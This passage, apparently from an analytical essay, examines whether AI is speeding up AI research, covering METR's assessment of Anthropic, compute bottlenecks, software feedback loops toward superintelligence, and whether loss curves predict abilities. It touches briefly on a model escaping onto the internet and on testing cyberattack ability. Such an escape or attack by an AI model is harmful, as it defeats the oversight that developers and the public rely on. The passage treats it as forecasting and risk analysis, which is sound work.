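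METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the equation for the speed of progress, the remaining explanations are that algorithmic efficiency grew faster or that a given gain in effective compute added more points. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors had a large influence in late 2025. The staff it interviewed disagreed. As Brinsa recounts, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

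Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny says the redactions include key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks, and estimates of algorithmic progress. The missing estimates matter most here because algorithmic progress is the growth of $A$ itself. Readers have only a slope measured against calendar time and an assurance about compute, and they have to infer the rest.

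Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

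### A policy threshold that needs both measurements

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Overall capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
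2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research and development, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition concerns calendar speed, so a smooth curve of progress against compute is irrelevant to it. The second requires accounting for compute. If Anthropic had only multiplied its training runs by a hundred, it could have met the first condition and failed the second. Anyone applying the policy therefore needs to plot progress against both time and compute, even though they are worried about speed.

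Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends on the baseline, which the policy defines as the fastest sustained earlier rate of progress. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger.

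The second condition is hard to settle because companies use compute for research as well as for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to give them more compute to test those ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. After accounting for the likely growth in research compute, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

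Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic progress must become 2.5 times as fast. If only labour increases, it must rise 5.3-fold. If research compute rises in step with labour, both need to rise only 2.5-fold, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If some of the added labour comes from hiring, AI's share is smaller still.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it, so the argument is only about what probably happened. One could also argue that AI deserves credit for the extra compute, since slower researchers would have had less use for it. That may be a fair defence when applied to the policy threshold, but it doesn't apply to a software feedback loop, where the developer is assumed to have no more chips to give its researchers. Anthropic's compute has been growing quickly, so its recent record can't directly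 test what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

### Two breaks in the trend

Progress on ECI accelerated once before AI could do much research. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. In its study of four capability metrics, Epoch AI tested eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions on later models. For the three metrics that accelerated, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

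Those three metrics rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on such tasks, though it had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

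In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum writer nostalgebraist uses this history to offer a rival explanation of METR's finding. On this account, the 2024 break was an acceleration in OpenAI's models, which then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had one doubling, rather than the frontier as a whole speeding up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning a year later.

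The published scores from Epoch AI bear out the timing. The slopes below come from joining the first and last model in each period.

| Anthropic models | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet | February to October 2024 | 12 |
| Second Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2024 to September 2025 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |
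| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | September 2025 to July 2026 | 18 |

Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which matters a lot over periods this short. Still, Anthropic's slope hardly changed in 2024 and clearly rose after September 2025. The table also shows that before its own break, Anthropic was already improving at about the rate the frontier reached after OpenAI's break. This is a difficulty for nostalgebraist, because if Anthropic had only been late to the same technique, one might expect it to match OpenAI's pace, but it went faster. nostalgebraist answers that Anthropic started from a steeper slope, so the same doubling brought it to a faster pace. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's slope was steeper to begin with.

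The rival reading would also explain the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. A simpler possibility is that OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, so the earlier period includes that acceleration and the later change looks smaller.

METR's confidence about training compute does not by itself rule this out, at least on the public evidence, because developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little effect on total training compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it saw training compute in each domain and internal reinforcement learning metrics. So the evaluators may well have checked, but outsiders have to trust that they did.

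The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests, since METR accepts that factors other than AI helped to start the acceleration. They disagree about what sustains it now. If a feedback loop were gaining speed, the slope should keep getting steeper, whereas a single change in training should leave a straight line. So far the line looks straight. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that an internal Anthropic model has an AECI of 186.3, against 179.4 for the best public model, and a commenter calculates that the pace of recent releases would have led to about 185 in mid-November. A few months of data can't settle the question, because a weak loop helped by growing compute could also look straight for a while.

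Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, with the same slope before and after. That reading is hard to maintain because the unreleased models in METR's data keep climbing at the new rate. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. That would leave less acceleration to explain, and part of the change might have come from moving to a bigger model.

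### From better models to more research labour

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. A higher ECI score gives the developer more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort raises the score again. These stages correspond to the model's assumption that AI labour grows with $A$, the exponent $\alpha$, and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. He changed his mind most about the first stage, which he now considers much stronger than he had thought because a moderate rise in ECI led to a large rise in labour.

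Cotra estimates the size of the rise by working backwards from the doubling. Researchers can speed up only the part of progress that comes from better methods, so if the pace of overall progress doubles while compute growth stays the same, methods must improve more than twice as fast. For example, if compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold in a year, effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling that pace means 144-fold growth in a year. With compute still growing fourfold, efficiency has to grow 36-fold, which is 3.3 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3, and she widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

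She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easy ideas also run out faster at the higher pace, she thinks the figure today may be about 10. She means that every researcher would have to do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and typing, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

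In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good, but it deserves little weight because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. Anthropic had also mentioned a figure of 4 for its Mythos model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought that figure, defined in the same demanding way, was very unlikely to be true.

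Kwa (2026) starts from code instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is worth as much as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. It is far from certain that each line is worth as much, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

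The cleanest evidence comes from the experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and the researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8, although the two models are only four months and 7.5 ECI points apart in Epoch AI's table. The experiment directly measures the relation in Davidson's first stage, but on one well-specified task of the kind where AI does best.

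The simple model also assumes that AI labour is proportional to efficiency. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt roughly guesses that once AI matches top human researchers, a tenfold gain in effective compute would give three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within its profession. Copies and speed together give 3.75 times the labour, so the improvement in ability must be worth another factor of about 2.7 for labour to rise tenfold, as the model assumes.

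That is a modest requirement if the best researchers at an AI company are far more productive than the median one, as Greenblatt believes. His figure of 1.2 is uncertain, with error bars he describes as huge. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams people take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, and successive versions of OpenAI's early reasoning models improved by similar steps on competition problems.

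### From more labour to more research

The compute-bottleneck objection is that extra labour soon stops helping because every idea has to wait for chips. In its moderate form this is the exponent $\alpha$, and more labour always helps somewhat. The strong form sets a ceiling. One formula with a ceiling, again giving labour and compute equal weight, is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{-1/2} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{-1/2}\right)^{-2}$$

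With $K$ fixed at 1, no amount of labour can raise research input more than fourfold.

| Increase in labour | Research input, no ceiling ($\alpha = 0.5$) | Research input, ceiling of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.3× |
| 100× | 10× | 3.3× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 3.8× |

At ten times the labour, the two formulas give results too close for Anthropic's record to distinguish, but at a thousand times they differ by a factor of eight. With the ceiling, a software feedback loop must eventually fade whatever the value of $\lambda/\beta$, because more labour eventually adds almost nothing.

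Davidson thinks METR's finding refutes the strictest version of the compute bottleneck argument, which he has seen economists endorse. Labour growth sped up and compute growth did not, yet progress still roughly doubled. But he accepts that compute could become a bottleneck later, which is the version he always considered most plausible. He also notes that progress might slow if many methods help only at larger training scales. His view of this stage has therefore shifted only a little.

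Even that refutation depends on whether compute for experiments grew. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded it along with labour, the company never tested the bottleneck. METR's assurance doesn't settle this, because it covers only faster growth in training compute, and a company can move chips from other uses to experiments without changing its largest training runs.

OpenAI's experience suggests that chips are a bottleneck. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) summarises charts the company published in November 2026. Its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's. We would expect this pattern if researchers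 were waiting for chips, but they could also have been running larger experiments or choosing them better, in which case the count would understate the gain.

Choosing better experiments is the main way around the compute bottleneck. Greenblatt expects large returns to ability because the best research scientists make much more progress with the same compute than the median one does. More copies of an average researcher would compete for the same chips, while a better researcher would need fewer runs to learn the same thing. The formulas above treat a tenfold increase in labour the same whether it comes from more researchers or better ones, so they may underestimate progress from AI that gets smarter and be about right for AI that only gets cheaper.

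Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw nothing obvious that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further in the coming year. This is one of the most important claims in the assessment, but it is also one of the hardest to evaluate because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### From more research to better models

Some of the recent speed-up may have come from research getting easier. Reinforcement learning gave developers a productive new area to work on, so the same effort produced more progress. Davidson counts this as evidence that his last stage, from effort to capability, is a little stronger than he had thought. He also argues that, since progress did accelerate, sceptics who deny that AI labour was the cause have to credit something else. If they credit higher returns to research, those returns would also strengthen the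 loop once AI does take over the research. nostalgebraist's reading would therefore weaken the case that the loop has started but slightly strengthen the case that it could work. This holds only if the higher returns last. If reinforcement learning was a one-off source of easy gains, it is weak evidence about how hard later ideas will be to find.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Better models would speed up researchers, who would then produce better models sooner. But she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally ($\alpha = 0.5$), and in that case a loop on fixed chips compounds only if $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 2. She also points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed, because ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows no faster than before.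 In practice compute is growing too, which makes compounding easier than the fixed-chip condition suggests.

Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate the research soon, because AI is better at it than he had realised and is improving faster. He became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks that could still go either way, and is less confident of it than the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Even without such an acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doesn't think people could handle that.

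Greenblatt's median guess for the first year after full automation is higher, at a millionfold gain in effective compute from better software, or about five years of progress at the old rate. He starts from 20,000 AI researchers, each running at 50 times human speed and roughly as good as the tenth-best human in the field. By the end of the year there would be 20 million, each running at 200 times human speed and around six standard deviations better than the best human. A developer whose training compute grew fourfold a year would need ten years to get the same gain from compute alone.

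He calls these estimates speculative, and the last one is the hardest to interpret. In AI research, where the best people are much more productive than the merely good, he expects greater ability to keep raising productivity some way beyond the human range. In other fields, it may add little soon after the top of that range, so a researcher far better than any human could achieve only slightly more than the best humans.

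## From a smooth score to the abilities that matter

Even a perfect forecast of a model's score isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. In the notation used earlier, the forecast gives $s$, but the ability $a = g(s)$ also depends on $g$, and people usually learn the shape of $g$ only after someone has built the model. If $g$ is flat for a long stretch and then steep, the score can rise steadily for years with little change in ability before a useful or dangerous ability suddenly appears.

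### The 2021 exchange over GPT-3

In late 2021, Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a chart in a forum discussion of the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. It showed language models' results on Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction. The test measures perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. GPT-3 was one or two years of ordinary progress ahead of the trend, which Barnett didn't find very impressive. He suggested that OpenAI had seen a chance to put a lot of compute into language models before anyone else did.

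Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had argued that scaling would keep working, replied that perplexity measures the wrong thing precisely. The scores don't show why a model at 0.80 bits per character (another unit for the same thing) should be useful when a model at 0.90 is largely useless. He wrote an imaginary interview with a forecaster who can extend the line as far as anyone likes and knows how much GPU time another improvement of 0.01 will take. The forecaster doesn't know how much revenue that improvement will bring, which ability will come next, how large a model must be to learn a task from a few examples, or at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet.

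Yudkowsky agreed. He said he cared about a smooth graph of perplexity against compute only where it had a known connection to questions like Gwern's. He wrote that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over the last million years. Someone who had watched AI develop on a few other planets could mark where each ability appears on the curve, but nobody has made those observations.

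Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast revenue, the jobs AI does, or any benchmark in use, and that critics who thought these were the wrong measures should propose better ones. Yudkowsky said that the right milestone is much easier to pick in hindsight. He thought it mattered that GPT-3 had become useful through prompting, without retraining, but he couldn't have turned this into a bet beforehand. Someone in the thread challenged him to bet on a precisely defined jump that Christiano didn't expect and that would happen well before the end of the world. Choosing a milestone in advance is hard, but that also makes Yudkowsky's view very hard to test.

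Barnett replied with evidence from a Google paper about a chatbot, in which human ratings of how sensible and specific its answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. He expected most concrete measures to behave like this, with a few exceptions such as arithmetic. He found it a little suspicious that the smooth quantities were always easy to measure and the jumpy ones were always hard to measure. He also asked why Gwern trusted straight lines plotted against compute but not against time, since the two seem similar.

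A line plotted against compute, through models that share a method, deserves more trust than a line plotted against the date, which also depends on budgets and new ideas. But this does little to address Gwern's complaint, which was about the vertical axis, and that axis is the same on both charts. Knowing exactly how much compute a given perplexity will take doesn't help if nobody can say which abilities come at that perplexity.

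Another commenter argued that if nobody published predictions of abilities from scale, probably nobody could make them, since they would have been worth a fortune. The commenter granted that OpenAI's decision to pay for GPT-3 was a kind of prediction that a bigger model would be able to do something valuable.

I think the best defence of the smooth line came from a reader who compared it with Moore's law. People who believed the chart of transistor density correctly expected much more to come, even though nobody could have used it to predict the iPhone or when microcontrollers would become cheap enough to replace simple switches.

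Go is an easier case, as Gwern himself accepted, because there the score is the thing people care about. A forecaster can draw the trend in programs' Elo, add a horizontal line for human champions, and read off when the two will cross. At Christiano's 200 Elo a year, a program that starts 200 points below a champion should win 24% of their games, and two years later it should win 76%. That is a fast change, but anyone with the chart could have predicted it. The method works because champions have ratings too, and nobody has worked out the equivalent rating for an ability like breaking into a bank's computers.

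### How a smooth quantity produces an abrupt one

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the model succeeds with probability

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

On a 100-step task, a model with 90% reliability per step would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. Reliability of 99% per step gives a 37% chance of success, and 99.9% gives 90%.

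The table relates this to compute. It uses an invented exponent, under which the error rate per step falls by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) for every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 73% | 4% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
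| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The error rate is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a developer who went directly from 10 units of compute to 1,000 would see success on the long task rise from 4% to 73%. A commenter in the 2021 thread thought something like this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. The ability may follow a continuous S-curve, but developers scale up in discrete steps, and one step can land a model halfway up the curve. A careful developer could fill in the gap with intermediate training runs, which cost comparatively little.

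Anyone who knows $n$ and $p$ could also predict the leap in the table, but people rarely know either for real tasks. Steps differ in difficulty, one mistake makes others more likely, and models can sometimes repair their errors. If a model that is 99% reliable at each step learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.9% and its success rate on the long task rises from 37% to 90%. Its first-attempt accuracy stays the same, so a forecaster who tracked only that would miss the improvement.

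Conversely, many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth curve. Gwern suspected that the perplexity curve is an average over hundreds or thousands of separate S-curves. Suppose 1,000 skills each switch on suddenly, at points spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of compute. The average score then rises in a nearly straight line, with 200 new skills for every tenfold increase in compute. An observer could forecast that number accurately without knowing which skills they will be. If one of the thousand is dangerous and nobody knows where it lies, it has a 20% chance of appearing within any particular tenfold increase, which is useful to know but doesn't tell us when it will appear.

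### The debate over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which language models scored near chance until they reached a certain size. Researchers called abilities that appeared this way emergent, and many people took them as evidence that larger models would bring unpleasant surprises.

Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the apparent jumps could come from the way researchers scored the answers. For example, a sum with a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. The probabilities multiply, as in the example of the 100 steps, so a model that gets each digit right half the time will get 3% of such sums right. At 80% per digit it gets 33%, and at 95% it gets 77%. Plotting only correct sums therefore makes steady improvement on digits look like a sudden ability.

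Recording partial credit matters for forecasting because it gives researchers a trend to extrapolate before the headline score moves. But it doesn't make the ability arrive more gradually for the people who use it. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct.

The scoring explanation doesn't cover every case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the metric sometimes removes the jump, but that Zhao and colleagues found other breakthroughs in 2025 that stayed "stubbornly emergent". Du and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2024, in which abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Models of different sizes with the same loss tended to do about equally well on tasks. If that held generally, loss would be the right axis, but researchers would have to cross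 each threshold to find it unless smaller experiments gave some sign of where it was.

### Predicting task results from loss or compute

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked how often results followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or was too noisy to show a usable trend.

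Small choices in study design could change the results. On the question-answering test CoQA, models trained on one body of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. One test seemed to have no trend, but only because the models in one of the studies covered too narrow a range of loss.

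A more encouraging result comes from Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped loss altogether and predicted accuracy directly from training compute with the formula

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy on a scale where random guessing scores zero, $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ differ between benchmarks. They chose it because it fitted their data, but the example of the 100 steps leads to nearly the same formula. When errors are rare, $-\log P$ is approximately $n$ times the error rate per step, so if the error rate falls as a power of compute, $-\log P$ does too. A longer task simply has a larger $A$.

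Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. They also found that predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, made the predictions worse because the errors from the two steps compound.

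These are good forecasts, but the models shared a training recipe, and the researchers fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because results below that were too noisy. The method therefore works once an ability has begun to show, while Gwern was asking when it would begin. The range is also short, because a 6.7-fold increase in compute takes about 16 months at fourfold growth a year.

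Before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI forecast the model's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with about a thousand times less compute. Krajewski and colleagues note that performance on individual problems sometimes fell as models grew, although the average improved smoothly.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues compared models with different training data and included many awkward tasks, whereas Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and used popular benchmarks that already gave a signal. Differences in training data alone can break the relation. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained on different data can perform differently at the same compute.

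Part of the difficulty may also come from averaging a model's losses into one number. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts task accuracy from the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, it did 44% better than the usual method of fitting an S-curve to average loss. This suggests that a model's predictions contain useful information that forecasters have not been using, and that some abilities that look unpredictable today may become predictable.

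All of this applies to models that have only been pretrained. After developers train them further, loss tracks ability much less closely. The table gives figures from Kaplan's essay for OpenAI's models, as they appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
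| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3, so loss doesn't predict even the order of the scores.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect across 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the models' ECI scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best downloadable models were improving overall. The release date stands in for everything perplexity misses, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies'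 models, particularly if a cap on perplexity led them to focus entirely on the later stages.

Even a good forecast of ECI can miss a change in how useful models are. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in January that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models but had tipped "across an invisible capability line", so that many harder coding problems suddenly became feasible. This is one user's impression, but it is the kind of event Gwern had in mind. METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time, stayed on its existing trend through Opus 4.5.

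### Whether a better y-axis would help

General capability has no natural unit, which makes it hard to design a better score, even if that is all forecasters need. Ten degrees Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the scale, but nobody can say whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is as large an improvement as going from 80% to 90%.

Let $s$ be a score and $h$ any smooth function that increases with it. Then $h(s)$ ranks every model in the same order as $s$, so a comparison of which model is better can't favour one over the other. But over time,

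$$\frac{d^2 h}{dt^2} = h''(s)\left(\frac{ds}{dt}\right)^2 + h'(s)\,\frac{d^2 s}{dt^2}$$

If $s$ rises in a straight line, the last term is zero, and $h$ accelerates wherever $h''$ is positive. So whether AI progress is speeding up can depend on which version of the score we plot.

METR's time horizon, for example, was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If progress is measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all previous progress combined, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon because that makes progress roughly linear, which is convenient for fitting trends but doesn't show that every doubling is the same gain in capability.

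Measuring a jump in years avoids part of this problem, because the answer is the same in any unit if everyone extends the same trend. In practice, people extend straight lines, and a line that is straight in one unit is curved in another. Suppose a score doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, and then reaches 64 instead of the expected 16. The new model is two years early on a logarithmic axis, but thirteen years early for someone who uses an ordinary axis and extends the last year's gain of 4 points.

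A sharp bend is harder to explain away, because a smooth change of units can't create one from a straight line. However, a change in the tests can also produce a bend. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. Some of the acceleration in ECI that year could have come from these new tests separating models more sharply. That could also explain why WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration.

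ECI doesn't solve the problem of units because it assumes that results on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, only shifted or stretched. Other curves can fit the data about as well but would give different gaps between the models' scores. Loss has a real unit, but it measures only how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz adds that loss also depends on the tokenizer and dataset, which makes it hard to compare across companies.

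Christiano prefers to measure progress in money, a unit people already understand. A doubling of unemployment would matter in a way that a 20-point rise in ECI might not. But revenue depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, and it doesn't reflect an ability that a company keeps for its own use or that a criminal uses in secret. A defender of gradual progress in the 2021 thread didn't count a product's first revenue as a discontinuity, in line with AI Impacts' definition. That is reasonable for judging trends, but anyone worried about a dangerous ability wants to know when it will first appear.

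The most promising way around the problem is to measure the ability in question instead of general capability. Someone worried about cyberattacks can count how many simulated networks a model breaks into and record how far it gets in failed attempts. The count needs no conversion, and the partial results may give some warning before the first complete success. However, somebody has to think of the ability and build the test first. Pachocki has matched past abilities to levels of loss, but he expects the levels ahead to bring new abilities that nobody yet has a way to test, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*.

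## The 2026 loss records, read against the calendar and against compute

OpenAI's loss record is a good test of how much the choice of horizontal axis matters, because it covers four years of models evaluated on the same data. Pachocki reports how well each base model predicts a sample of OpenAI's own code that it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". To get the loss, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each token and averages the results.

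The table converts the loss levels Pachocki singles out into the geometric average of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. The levels are as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What Pachocki ties to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
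| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet reached |

Pachocki regards most AI methods as ways of using intelligence that comes from a simpler process, which is training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. He also points out that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. The loss record therefore doesn't measure what models gain by reasoning at length.

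Yudkowsky replied that nobody had predicted where on this axis each ability would fall, which continues his 2021 complaint. The last row of the table does little to answer him, because it gives a level of loss but no particular ability.

### Seven times faster than what?

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted their two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. The slope was 0.022 a year before the bend in February 2026 and 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as steep. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for that ratio as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The choice of slope matters a lot for forecasts, since going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one.

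Standard scaling laws point to a slowdown instead. If effective compute $C$ grows at a steady rate and $L = E + KC^{-\kappa}$, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\kappa\,(L - E)\,\frac{d \ln C}{dt}$$

As the loss approaches its floor $E$, the same growth in effective compute produces a smaller fall each year. So if the law held throughout and the loss began falling seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must have begun growing more than seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year before the bend, as in the ordinary year described earlier, it would have had to grow by a factor of more than 40 million a year afterwards, which is absurd. More plausibly, it had been growing much more slowly than 12-fold a year before the bend.

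The individual models support this. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.91 took at most 15 months, or at least 0.064 a year. Loss then stayed nearly flat up to GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz pointed out. GPT-4.5 did better in early 2025 because it was larger, but its successors went back to about GPT-4's level. The "old trend" of 0.022 a year averages a quick drop and a long plateau.

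We can use the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a rough yardstick. If GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, as Greenblatt supposes, and we ignore the floor, we can convert each later change in loss into a multiple of effective compute.

| Period | Loss | Effective compute if GPT-4's step was 10× | If it was 30× |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.99 to 0.91 | 10× | 30× |
| GPT-4 to early 2026 | 0.91 to 0.90 | 1.4× | 1.6× |
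| Nine months at the new slope | 0.90 to 0.78 | 45× | 280× |

The gain in the last row is remarkably large for nine months. But the total gain since GPT-4 is between 60× and 430×, whereas steady growth of 12× a year would have given about 9,000×. By this measure, OpenAI fell far behind the ordinary pace in pretraining and then made up part of the gap. Including a floor raises the estimates (to between 120× and 1,200× for a floor of 0.5) but doesn't change that conclusion. The exact multiples are not very reliable, because the calculation rests on a single earlier step and a guess about its size.

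### What could have bent the line

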